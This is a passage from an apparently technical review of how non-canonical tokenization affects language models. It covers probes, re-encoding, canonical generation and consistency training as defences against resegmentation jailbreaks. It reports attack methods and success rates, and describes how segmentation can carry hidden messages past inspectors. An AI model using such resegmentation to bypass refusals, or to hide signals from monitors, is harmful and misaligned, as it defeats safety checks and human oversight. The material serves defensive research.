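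Experiments on other models suggest that re-encoding can lose information about what a model is about to write. An informal post, *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, describes a model with about 600,000 parameters that learned three-digit addition. Probes could read each digit of the answer perfectly from the hidden states just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues saw a similar pattern when the much larger DeepSeek V3 solved systems of equations in writing, with each intermediate value appearing in the hidden states right before the model wrote it. If re-encoding removes that position, a probe can't read the hidden states there.

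The change can also affect the rest of the transcript, because every later position can attend to the split word, and Jain and colleagues found that models treat different segmentations only partly alike. One stray split usually has little effect, so a probe on the re-encoded text should be nearly right if the original had only a few non-canonical tokens. The probe becomes less reliable as the number of these tokens grows.

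Such a probe could also report a signal that the model never had. Wolf and colleagues' refusal probe detected harmful requests much less often when they were resegmented than when they were in canonical tokens. Suppose a model complies with a resegmented request and shows no refusal signal. An inspector who later re-encodes the transcript and runs the probe will find a strong refusal signal, and might conclude that the model recognized the request as one to refuse and answered anyway.

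### Running a probe on the original activations

The original activations can reveal computation that does not appear in the text. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" and inserted filler before the answer. The text contains only the question, the filler and the answer. The researchers tried to recover the intermediate values, here 74 and 6, from the hidden states at the filler positions.

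They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to hidden states from earlier layers and shows which tokens those states point to. They subtracted the average result across many questions, which removed tokens that appeared every time. They added up the scores over all filler positions and gave the 50 highest-ranked tokens to another language model, which, without seeing the question, guessed what the first model had been working on.

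With the better of two such judges, this recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and task. Without a judge, the values were among the top two candidates in 35% to 85% of cases. The judge helped mostly by using context. It did much worse when the researchers removed the words from its list and left only the numbers.

To test whether the model used these hidden states, Brauer and colleagues replaced the stored information at the filler positions with that from another question. The questions added the same number to different facts, such as a person's age at death. With 100 dots as filler, the other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The hidden states at the dots therefore affected the answer, though other positions clearly mattered too.

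These tasks favoured the method. The researchers scored recovery only on questions the model had answered correctly, each intermediate value was a number or a name, and no model had been trained to hide its work. The logit lens can't detect information that doesn't correspond to any token in the vocabulary. Nobody has applied the method to non-canonical outputs. Outside researchers can't use it on closed models because it requires access to the hidden states.

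Non-canonical tokens also pose a problem for probes trained only on canonical text. Wolf and colleagues' topic probe, for example, became less accurate after random resegmentation. The hidden states may have held less information about the topic, or they may have held it in a form the probe couldn't read. A new probe trained on non-canonical text could help tell which.

If the system logged the token IDs, an inspector with the same version of the model can rerun it on the exact sequence and compute nearly identical hidden states. The inspector therefore doesn't need the original activations, which would take up far more storage than the tokens.

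## Checking and enforcing canonical tokens

A company that runs a model handles every token ID that goes in and comes out, so it can replace unusual segmentations, look for them, or stop the model from writing them without retraining it.

### Re-encoding the input

The simplest protection against adversarial tokenization is to accept only text, so that the service's own tokenizer chooses the segmentation. A service that has to accept token IDs can decode them and encode the text again before passing it to the model. The sequences [th, en], [the, n] and [t, h, e, n] all reach the model as [then].

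Geh and colleagues call this an obvious defence but argue that it is complete only if the tokenizer is bijective, meaning that texts and token sequences match one to one. They say that most deployed models use tokenizers with duplicate tokens, which have different IDs but decode to the same string.

These duplicates don't reopen the attack. After re-encoding, the model receives

encode(decode(original tokens)),

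which depends only on the decoded text. Gemma 2 has two IDs for "q", but the tokenizer will return the same one whichever of them the attacker sends. A bijective tokenizer wouldn't even need this defence, because it would allow only one token sequence for each text. Re-encoding does lose the caller's choice of ID, which matters only to someone who wanted a particular duplicate.

Re-encoding can change the text itself when a token holds only part of a multi-byte character, because common software drops the fragment or replaces it with a placeholder symbol. Vieira and colleagues avoided this by writing their own version of BPE that works directly on bytes. With the faulty conversion, the model still receives canonical tokens, but for a slightly different text. If the service also uses a safety classifier, it should give the classifier the converted text, so that both models receive the same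 request.

Chat prompts also contain special tokens, such as the one that opens the assistant's turn, and each has a reserved ID. If a user's ordinary tokens spell out a special token and the encoder converts them to the reserved ID, the user can forge part of the conversation. The service has to encode such strings in user text as ordinary characters.

Encoding the parts of a prompt separately can leave non-canonical tokens where the parts meet. *AdversariaLLM* found this mistake in earlier attack software, which checked only the attacker's string and missed merges between that string and the surrounding text. The AdversariaLLM toolbox encodes the whole conversation at once, and a service can do the same.

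Re-encoding the input blocks only attacks that depend on segmentation. An attacker can still weaken refusals with typos, because they are part of the text and re-encoding preserves them.

### What callers lose

Geh and colleagues note that some users need token-level access for fine-tuning or for embedding, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Without that access, callers also couldn't regroup digits, a change that nearly doubled Llama-3.1-8B's arithmetic score in tests by Zheng and colleagues.

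Such an interface would make some research impossible. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) gives models the same token twice and records which token they predict next. If the token is "ha" and the vocabulary also contains "haha", re-encoding could merge the two copies into one token and invalidate the test. The paper also identifies tokens by ID within each model, because two different IDs can look the same when printed.

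Reinforcement learning programs that send a model's own tokens back in later prompts would run into retokenization drift again. A service could avoid this by recording the IDs it generates, restoring those, and re-encoding everything else.

Open-weight models remain exposed because whoever runs the model can skip the re-encoding step. A company that hosts an open-weight model can protect its own service but not other copies. For those, the resistance has to be in the model itself. Wolf and colleagues and Steger and colleagues tested retraining methods meant to build it in.

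### Checking the output

Re-encoding can also show whether a model has written non-canonical tokens. The check has five steps:

1. Save the token IDs that the model generates. In vLLM, the option "return_token_ids" adds them to the reply.
2. Decode them to bytes without changing any spaces or removing any markers.
3. Encode the result with the same version of the tokenizer.
4. Line up the two sequences by their position in the text and mark each stretch where they differ.
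5. Compare the number of such stretches with the usual number for the same model, language and sampling method.

Decoding and re-encoding a text to check that its tokens are canonical takes little time. The watermarking program in *Look It Up* does this after every token, which takes an average of 0.70 milliseconds per token with Llama 2 7B. A check on finished replies needs to do it only once per reply.

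A single difference means little, because ordinary replies sometimes contain one. At the highest rate in the audit by Dong and Qin, about one cluster per 3,250 tokens, a 2,000-token reply would contain 0.6 clusters on average. If clusters were independent, about 0.4% of ordinary replies of this length would have four or more. A service that flagged all of these would raise about 4,000 false alarms per million ordinary replies, so it would need a stricter threshold or a second check. Models also tend to repeat an unusual split, so it makes sense to count each split word only once per reply.

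Deliberate fragmentation can be much easier to spot. Wang and colleagues describe an attack in which a contractor fine-tunes a model to write fragmented text, and the company that deploys it pays for the extra computation. On 50 ordinary questions, the fine-tuned model wrote 2.56 times as many tokens as the original, although its visible answers were about 10% shorter.

Wang and colleagues tried five detection methods, which look for unnatural prompts or repetitive text. At least one method flagged 18% of the altered model's question-and-answer pairs, but also 22% of the original model's, so these methods couldn't distinguish the two models. They didn't test re-encoding as a defence, but they did measure fragmentation by dividing the number of generated tokens by the number after re-encoding. This ratio averaged 3.65 for the altered model and 1.00 for the original, so a company that tracked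 it would notice the attack.

A sender could keep the ratio at 1 by moving token boundaries without adding tokens, so the check should compare the tokens themselves as well as their number.

### Innocent mismatches

Some mismatches arise because certain decoders tidy up spaces, for example by deleting a space before a full stop, so the re-encoded text differs from what the model wrote. Dong and Qin turned this feature off. They also excluded replies that ended in the middle of a multi-byte character and replies that spelled out a special token in ordinary tokens.

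A reply can also look non-canonical because it was cut off. GPT-2's tokenizer normally encodes two line breaks as two tokens if a word follows, but as one token at the end of a text. If a reply reaches its length limit just after two line breaks, the check will report a difference that would not have appeared if the reply had continued for one more word.

Mismatches also arise if the inspector checks a reply as it appears in the next prompt, because chat software may have removed the model's reasoning or rewritten its tool calls. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes another case, in which one of the model's control markers leaks into the visible text and the chat interface re-encodes it as several ordinary tokens instead of the reserved ID. An inspector can avoid these mismatches by checking the reply exactly as the model generated it, before any other program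 processes it.

### Allowing only canonical tokens

A service can also prevent non-canonical output altogether. Once a sequence is non-canonical, it normally stays that way, so it is enough to block the token that would make it so. Chatzi and colleagues call this canonical generation. Vieira and colleagues proposed it independently and call the result a locally canonicalized model. At each step, the program changes the probability of every possible next token t to

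P(t) / Z if adding t keeps the sequence canonical, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability of the tokens that remain.

Suppose a model with the toy vocabulary starts a text with "the" 90% of the time and "th" 10% of the time. After "the" it stops. After "th" it writes "e" 80% of the time, "o" 15% or "m" 5%, and then stops. The program has to block "e" after "th", because the tokenizer encodes "the" as a single token. The remaining probabilities add up to Z = 0.20, and dividing by Z raises "o" to 0.15 / 0.20 = 75% and "m" to 25%.

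The table compares this with standard generation and with a program that discards every non-canonical output and starts again.

| Output | Standard generation | Canonical generation | Starting again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [the] | 90% | 90% | 97.8% |
| [th, e] | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| [th, o] | 1.5% | 7.5% | 1.6% |
| [th, m] | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

Starting again keeps the canonical outputs in their original proportions. Vieira and colleagues call the resulting distribution globally canonicalized and consider it the correct solution in principle. But if only a small share of outputs are canonical, the program needs many attempts. Canonical generation finishes every output it starts, even after an unlucky token such as "th", which makes "tho" and "thm" five times as likely as before. Vieira and colleagues call this distortion "warping". Generating several outputs and choosing among them with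 weights that correct for warping can reduce it, but this takes more computation.

### Guarantees and speed

Both papers prove that canonical generation brings a model's token sequences closer to those in its training data, as measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. This is because all the training sequences are canonical, and canonical generation never makes a canonical sequence less likely.

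Starting again also guarantees an improvement equal to −log₂ of the share of canonical outputs. In the example, this share is 92%, so the improvement is about 0.12 bits.

Chatzi and colleagues point out that the guarantee for canonical generation doesn't extend to the text. In the example, the standard model produces the word "the" 98% of the time, counting both segmentations, but canonical generation lowers this to 90%.

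Checking every token in a large vocabulary at every step would be slow. Chatzi and colleagues instead add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability and rank the tokens by the result. Picking the top token is equivalent to ordinary sampling. If that token would make the sequence non-canonical, the program moves down the ranking until it finds one that doesn't, which samples tokens with exactly the rescaled probabilities. Most models assign nearly all the probability to canonical tokens, so the first candidate usually passes.

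Each check is also quick. Vieira and colleagues prove that a BPE sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens is canonical, so the program only has to check the last token and the new one.

Vieira and colleagues' proof doesn't cover the step in which most tokenizers first divide text into chunks. For example, GPT-2 encodes two line breaks as separate tokens when a word follows, but the pair test would forbid that pair. They searched ordinary text for wrongly forbidden pairs and made exceptions for them, which occasionally lets a non-canonical sequence through.

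### The measured cost

Chatzi and colleagues compared standard and canonical generation on German outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell gives the number for standard generation first, then the number for canonical generation. Every task has its own quality score, and higher is better.

| Task | Llama, quality | Llama, ms per token | Qwen, quality | Qwen, ms per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
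| Translation | 0.72 / 0.70 | 19 / 20 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 18 / 19 |
| Correcting typos | 0.62 / 0.61 | 20 / 23 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 18 / 18 |
| Rephrasing | 0.84 / 0.84 | 20 / 20 | 0.89 / 0.88 | 18 / 20 |
| Maths problems | 0.37 / 0.37 | 20 / 21 | 0.63 / 0.62 | 18 / 20 |

Canonical generation took up to 15% longer per token. Quality fell in six of the eight comparisons and never rose. Only the drop in Qwen's translation score exceeds the reported margin of error, but the consistent direction suggests a slight real loss. Chatzi and colleagues attribute the loss to the model sometimes having to continue along an unlikely path.

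The table covers only cases where standard generation would have produced a non-canonical output. In all other cases the two methods give the same result, so the average loss across all outputs would be much smaller. Non-canonical outputs made up 6% of Llama's translations, so a loss of 0.02 on each would lower the overall average by about 0.001.

Vieira and colleagues measured how well models predict existing text, but not the quality of what they write. On Wikipedia articles, canonical generation lowered the loss of Llama 3.1 8B from 248.2 to 245.8 bits per text, or about 1%. On newspaper text, the loss stayed at 161.5 bits. Fine-tuning two small GPT-2 models with the restriction lowered the loss by at most 0.3 bits compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

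The restriction interferes more when a model gives more probability to noncanonical segmentations. For one Wikipedia passage with odd spacing around its punctuation, the canonical sequence gets only 2.7% of the probability that GPT-2 assigns across all segmentations. A model trained to fragment its text, like the one in Wang and colleagues' attack, would be an extreme case. Chatzi and colleagues' tests don't show how well such a model would write if restricted to canonical tokens.

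### Re-encoding compared with paraphrasing

Re-encoding leaves the text unchanged but removes all the information in its segmentation. If a sender uses the six segmentations of "then" for six different messages, all six become [then], and no receiver can tell which message the sender meant.

Some information can still leak through the token count. If a sender can add 0 to 15 tokens to a reply and the service reports the original count, the count alone can carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Reporting the canonical count instead would prevent this.

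Neither re-encoding nor canonical generation blocks a message encoded in the choice of words. A sender who writes "big" for 0 and "large" for 1 can still get the message through, because the message is in the text itself rather than in its tokenization.

Paraphrasing is meant to remove messages hidden in word choice. Another model rewrites the text before the receiver sees it, and may replace "large" with "big", for example. This also removes the original segmentation, because the receiver gets new text with new tokens. But generating the whole text again takes extra compute and can change the meaning. Paraphrasing also tends to leave information in the content, such as which of several suitable examples the sender chose, and it can't safely reword numbers, quotations or much computer code. Re-encoding takes less compute, so a service can apply it to all text even if it can't paraphrase all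 of it.

### Why re-encoding afterwards is too late

Re-encoding a finished transcript changes the recorded tokens but not the computation that produced them. If a model wrote "521" as [5, 2, 1], it has already used two more forward passes than [521] would have needed, and replacing the three tokens with [521] afterward doesn't change its answer.

The rest of the reply may also depend on the original segmentation. Suppose a model splits a word early in its reasoning to mark a choice and later writes a sentence that follows from that choice. Re-encoding removes the split but leaves the later sentence unchanged.

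To prevent this, a service has to intervene while the model is writing. Canonical generation does so at every token. A service could also pause the model at intervals, re-encode the reply so far, and recompute the hidden states. This would remove the model's access to its earlier segmentation, though the words already written might still reflect that segmentation. With either method, the model could still do hidden work within a single pass or at ordinary canonical tokens.

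## Training models to respond alike to every segmentation

Developers can train a model to respond to a prompt the same way however the text is split into tokens. Unlike re-encoding, this training can protect every copy of the model.

### From translation to safety

The idea comes from machine translation. Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, trained translation models on a new random segmentation of each sentence every time it appeared. In most language pairs, this raised scores by one to two points on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. The gains were larger on text unlike the training data, such as patents translated from English into German, where the score rose from 15.6 to 25.8.

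Kudo designed a new tokenizer to produce varied segmentations, because ordinary BPE returns only one. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) got the same variety from BPE by randomly skipping merges, usually one in ten, during training only. Scores rose by up to 2.3 points over ordinary BPE. The models also handled misspelled input better, although they had not been trained on misspellings.

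One of their results resembles a later finding about language models. On a large dataset of 16 million English-French sentence pairs, ordinary BPE scored 34.4. Varying the segmentation of only the English input raised the score to 34.8, but also varying the French text that the model had to produce lowered it to 33.7.

The gains in accuracy shrink as training data grows. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) found BPE-dropout most useful when both pretraining and fine-tuning text were scarce. For models trained on far more text, the main reason to use it is robustness.

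Resegmentation can also serve as a defence without training. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) applied BPE-dropout to incoming prompts to break up the optimized strings that some attackers add to requests. With 40% of merges skipped, the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna-7B and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco-7B. But Vicuna also gave worse answers and complied with 11% of plain harmful requests, up from 6%. The paper speculated that using BPE-dropout during fine-tuning could teach models to refuse resegmented requests too.

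### Random segmentations in language model training

Steger and colleagues tested whether training on varied segmentations makes language models more robust to unusual ones at inference. They started from *StochasTok* (2025), a method that splits random tokens in two after the ordinary tokenizer has run. It works with any tokenizer and can be added to models that are already trained.

StochasTok can't produce every segmentation. In an example from Steger and colleagues, the vocabulary contains "re", "vol" and "ution" but neither "revol" nor "volution", so no series of two-way splits leads from [revolution] to [re, vol, ution]. It also produces some segmentations more often than others. With the toy vocabulary from the first section, two rounds of StochasTok turn [then] into [th, e, n] half the time and into [t, h, en] a quarter of the time, because [th, e, n] can come from [the, n] or [th,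 en].

They therefore designed two alternatives. StochasTok-uni chooses the number of splits for each token the way StochasTok does, but then picks uniformly at random from all the ways to split the token that many times. Uniform-k picks uniformly at random from all segmentations of the whole text at a fixed edit distance, so its tokens can also span the boundaries between canonical tokens.

The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B after fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions about spelling, such as which of four words has the most b's. The last column gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the test questions had random segmentations.

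| Segmentations in fine-tuning | Splits per canonical token | Accuracy, canonical | Change, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canonical only | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| StochasTok-uni | 0.1 | 94.8% | −8.8 |
| Uniform-k | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 |
| Uniform-k | 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 |

With one split for every two tokens, the choice of training method hardly matters for random segmentations. It matters more when an attacker searches for a segmentation that produces a wrong answer. Such a search cut the canonically trained model's accuracy from 94% to 6.1%, while a model trained with Uniform-k still answered 69.6% correctly.

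Steger and colleagues attribute the advantage of their methods to more even sampling and wider coverage, but a follow-up test suggests that coverage accounts for most of the advantage. Adding three-way splits to StochasTok made models more robust, whereas sampling more evenly from the segmentations it could already produce brought no significant improvement.

Applying StochasTok to the examples in a prompt can make a model more robust without changing its parameters. With five solved examples in canonical tokens, a search over segmentations reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the spelling questions from 83.8% to 18.8%. When StochasTok was applied to the examples, accuracy under attack was 50.4%. The gains were modest on general knowledge and reasoning questions, which were tested with random segmentations and ten examples.

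Varying segmentations during pretraining hurt performance more clearly. Steger and colleagues pretrained a model with 50 million parameters, adding one split for every two tokens. Its perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better) was 53.1 on canonical text, compared with 29.8 after ordinary pretraining. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 37.8% to 33.0%. They note that later fine-tuning could vary only the input's segmentation, so that the model doesn't learn to write non-canonical text.

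All of these tests used questions with a fixed set of answers, so they don't show whether the training would also protect refusals.

### Varying the answer or only the prompt

Wolf and colleagues prove that it matters which part of the text a training program resegments. Let q be the random rule that picks a segmentation for each training text. If the model has to predict the resegmented text, its average loss is

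loss on the text itself + H(q) + KL(q ‖ P).

H(q) is the entropy of the rule's choice, averaged over texts. The last term measures how much P, the model's probability distribution over a text's segmentations, differs from q. Training can reduce this term to zero but not H(q), so the lowest possible loss rises by H(q).

Suppose the rule writes "then" as [then] half the time and as [th, en] the other half. A model that knows for certain that the next word is "then" still can't know which segmentation the rule picked. The best it can do is give each a probability of 1/2, which costs

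−log₂(1/2) = 1 bit

every time the word appears. With canonical training text, the same model could give [then] a probability of 1 and lose nothing.

The model's probabilities for the two segmentations still add up to 1, so the extra bit doesn't mean that it predicts the text less well. But the probability of the canonical sequence alone is no longer a good estimate of that sum. Steger and colleagues found that perplexity rose from 29.8 to 53.1, or by 0.58 nats per token, and part of this rise is probably due to the probability that the model had learned to give to other segmentations.

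Now suppose the program resegments only the prompt, and the model has to predict a canonical answer. The average loss is then

H(answer | prompt) + KL(true answers ‖ model's answers) − average log(canonical share).

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the prompt. The second measures how far the model's probabilities for answers are from the true ones. The third is zero if the model puts all of an answer's probability on the answer's canonical tokens. Training can bring the last two terms to zero, so the lowest possible loss is the same as in ordinary training. This holds because the program picks the segmentation without using the answer. For example, "Paris" is the right answer to "What is the capital of France?" however the question is split.

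The proof concerns the best possible model, so it doesn't guarantee that a real model will keep its accuracy after fine-tuning on a few thousand prompts. The proof fits the translation results of Provilkov and colleagues, who found that on the largest dataset, varying the segmentation of the source text alone helped, while varying both source and target hurt.

### Consistency training step by step

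In consistency training, a model learns to behave on altered prompts as it already does on the originals. Wolf and colleagues applied this to segmentation, keeping the answers canonical as their proofs recommend:

1. Make two copies of the model. One, the reference, stays frozen. Training changes only the other, the student.
2. Give the reference a prompt in canonical tokens and let it write up to 128 tokens of an answer.
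3. Draw eight other segmentations of the prompt, with equal chances for all. On average, these have 3.62 times as many tokens as the canonical one. The markers of the chat format stay canonical.
4. Give the student each segmentation, followed by the reference's answer, and measure how much its behavior differs from the reference's.
5. Update the student to reduce the difference on the two worst segmentations and on the canonical prompt.

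If d₀ is the difference on the canonical prompt and d₁ and d₂ are the two largest differences on the others, the loss is

(d₀ + d₁ + d₂) / 3.

The d₀ term keeps the student's ordinary behavior roughly unchanged. Using only the worst two segmentations instead of all eight saves computation, and it made no detectable difference to robustness.

Wolf and colleagues measured the difference in several ways. Output matching compares the two models' probabilities for the next token at every position in the answer:

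d = Σ KL(reference's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities).

A simpler variant looks only at the probability the student gives to the token that the reference actually wrote. Activation matching compares hidden states, written h, and averages over all layers:

d = average of ‖h(student) − h(reference)‖² / ‖h(reference)‖².

The main version of activation matching compares hidden states only at the last token of the prompt, so it doesn't need the reference's answer. Another version also compares them across the answer.

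None of these methods requires labeling requests as harmful. If the reference model refuses a request in canonical tokens, the student learns to refuse it in other segmentations too. Training used 5,600 prompts, of which 1,547 were harmful requests from AdvBench and the rest were ordinary instructions.

### Results on OLMo-2-7B

The table shows the effect on the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B. Wolf and colleagues ran a new search for adversarial segmentations against each trained model, using 200 AdvBench requests held out of training. The third column shows how often the model refused harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. The last three columns show changes in percentage points on MMLU, on GSM8K, and on IFEval, which tests instruction-following.

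| Training | Attack success | Safe questions refused | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% | – | – | – |
| Own answers, canonical prompts | 32.5% | 10.2% | −2.0 | −4.2 | −6.7 |
| StochasTok on prompts and answers | 20.5% | 10.8% | −9.4 | −17.3 | −17.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, resegmented prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% | −5.8 | −12.8 | −18.5 |
| Output matching, written token only | 3.0% | 8.5% | −0.6 | −6.4 | −5.9 |
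| Output matching, all probabilities | 2.0% | 6.8% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Activation matching, last prompt token | 3.8% | 6.4% | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |

The canonical control in the second row shows that more training on the model's own answers gives little protection by itself. This training also lowers accuracy about as much as output matching does, so much of the loss from output matching may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the unusual segmentations.

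Ordinary fine-tuning on resegmented prompts protected the model equally well but reduced accuracy more. It used target answers to harmless prompts from a dataset instead of from the model itself. The 23.5% refusal rate may not be typical, since two other runs gave 9.2% and 11.0%.

Differences of one or two percentage points in attack success mean little here. Across three training runs, the success rate ranged from 1% to 3% for output matching and from 1% to 8% for last-token activation matching. Most of the other methods had only one run. The HarmBench classifier also rated all the trained models as safer than the untrained one. The refusal rates come from a keyword search, which misses some refusals.

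The training also protects against typos. On harmful requests with eight random character changes, the share of unsafe answers fell from 19.5% to zero after output matching and to 1% after last-token activation matching, although neither model was trained on altered spelling. The refusal signal inside the model also persisted. Under attack, the original refusal probe detected 92% of harmful requests after output matching, up from 32% before training.

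### What the protection depends on

Mild resegmentation in training isn't enough. When Wolf and colleagues trained with output matching on segmentations that had only 1.28 times the canonical number of tokens, attacks still succeeded 16.5% of the time. The rate was 2.0% when the segmentations had 3.62 times the canonical number.

The training also needs harmful requests. After a model was trained to match outputs on harmless prompts alone, the attack still succeeded on 31.5% of requests. This training had reduced the distance between the final hidden states for canonical and resegmented harmful prompts by about three quarters, so similar hidden states don't guarantee similar behavior. It also made the model more vulnerable to typos, and the model answered 26.5% of the altered requests unsafely. A model trained only on harmful requests refused more than a third of ordinary instructions.

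A fairly small share of harmful requests in the training prompts seems to be enough. With last-token activation matching, the attack succeeded on 3.5% of requests when a tenth of the training prompts were harmful and on 1.5% when half were. That difference is within chance variation between runs.

More segmentations of the same prompts don't make up for fewer prompts. On Llama-3.2-3B, output matching with the full set of prompts left an attack success rate of 2.2%. The rate was 6.0% with an eighth of the prompts, and 20.6% with an eighth of the prompts and eight times as many segmentations of each. This fits the proof that a prompt's segmentation carries no new information about the answer. The version of activation matching that includes the answer was much less sensitive to these changes, with rates of 1.3% to 2.6% across the settings. Each setting had only one training run.

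The main results may overstate the protection, because the training and test requests came from the same dataset. On Llama-3.2-3B, output matching reduced attack success on AdvBench from 39.4% to 2.2%, but on 200 requests from another dataset, WildJailbreak, it only halved the rate, from 32.4% to 16.1%. Activation matching that included the answer reduced the WildJailbreak rate to 9.5%, still far above the 1.3% it reached on AdvBench.

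### Smaller models and other attacks

Wolf and colleagues repeated the training on two smaller models and also ran BEAST, the attack that adds a string, against all three models. The table gives the attack success rates. The OLMo figures differ slightly from those above because they come from separate searches.

| Model | Attack | Untrained | Output matching | Activation matching, last prompt token |
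| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Resegmentation | 32.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | BEAST | 41.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Resegmentation | 38.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | BEAST | 46.5% | 73.5% | 24.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Resegmentation | 40.0% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | BEAST | 65.5% | 81.6% | 45.5% |

Both methods worked against resegmentation on all three models. But output matching made Gemma and OLMo more vulnerable to BEAST, so a developer who uses it to defend against resegmentation may make a model easier to attack in other ways. Results were also mixed for a third attack, Charmer, which changes characters in the request.

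Activation matching at the last prompt token reduced BEAST's success on every model, but the result for Gemma is weaker than it looks because 41% of the trained model's responses were degenerate (for example, one token repeated over and over), and Wolf and colleagues didn't count these as successful attacks. About 42% of the coherent responses were unsafe, not far below the untrained model's 46.5%.

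The same method also damaged the smaller models most, lowering Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K by 54 percentage points and Llama's on MMLU by 29. Including the answer in activation matching limited these losses to 8 and 0.5 points, but BEAST then succeeded on 76% of requests to Gemma. Every kind of training also made Llama refuse more harmless questions. Its refusal rate on them rose from 6% to 19% after output matching.

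Combined attacks also remain a weak point. Searching for segmentations inside a jailbreak template succeeded on 68% of requests to OLMo-2-7B before output matching and 24% after. The template alone succeeded on 16% of requests to the trained model, so the segmentation added much less than it had before training.

Nobody has published results of this training for a model with more than 7 billion parameters.

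### When training changes what the model writes

In its original form, StochasTok varies the segmentation of the answers as well as the prompts. Wolf and colleagues trained six versions of OLMo-2-7B this way, with different numbers of splits, and measured how many of the tokens each version generated were non-canonical.

| Tokens in training, relative to canonical | Attack success | Non-canonical tokens written |
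| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 times | 41.5% | 0.01% |
| 1.09 times | 37.0% | 1.7% |
| 1.24 times | 20.5% | 5.9% |
| 2.07 times | 11.5% | 84% |
| 2.50 times | 8.0% | 92% |
| 3.31 times | 4.5% | 42% |

With enough splits, this training protects a model about as well as consistency training does. But the best-protected version wrote 42% of its tokens non-canonically, while training that varied only the prompt kept the rate below 0.1%.

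We would expect this increase from the first proof, because a model reaches the lowest loss by reproducing the mix of segmentations in its training answers. The exact rates are harder to interpret because the model always wrote its most likely next token in this test, which doesn't reproduce the mix as random sampling would. This might be why the rate falls in the last row, but Wolf and colleagues don't explain the drop.

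A defence against manipulation through segmentation can make segmentation more useful for hiding messages. The entropy H(q), which raises the minimum loss, is also the most information a sender can hide while imitating the model's ordinary choices. In the example with two equally likely segmentations, each "then" could carry one bit without either choice looking suspicious.

By the formula from the section on signalling, the limit rises from 9.4 bits per 1,000 tokens at the background rate to about 980 bits when 42% of tokens are non-canonical. The second figure is too high for a real model, because a split always produces at least two non-canonical tokens and the formula treats each one as an independent choice. Still, if nearly half of a model's ordinary tokens were non-canonical, an inspector would have little chance of spotting a message by looking for unusual numbers of splits. The company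 could block non-canonical tokens during generation, but the more probability a model gives them, the more this distorts its output.

Varying only the prompt's segmentation during training might make a model worse at receiving hidden messages, because a model that treats [then] and [th, en] alike can't detect which one a sender chose. In OLMo-2-7B's final layer, output matching cut the average squared distance between the hidden states for canonical and randomly resegmented prompts from 0.346 to 0.054 for ordinary instructions, and from 0.454 to 0.014 for harmful requests. Nobody has tested whether a model could still read a message from the remaining difference. The training also kept the answers in their canonical tokenization, so the student never learned to ignore unusual tokens in its own reply, where a model could leave signals for itself.
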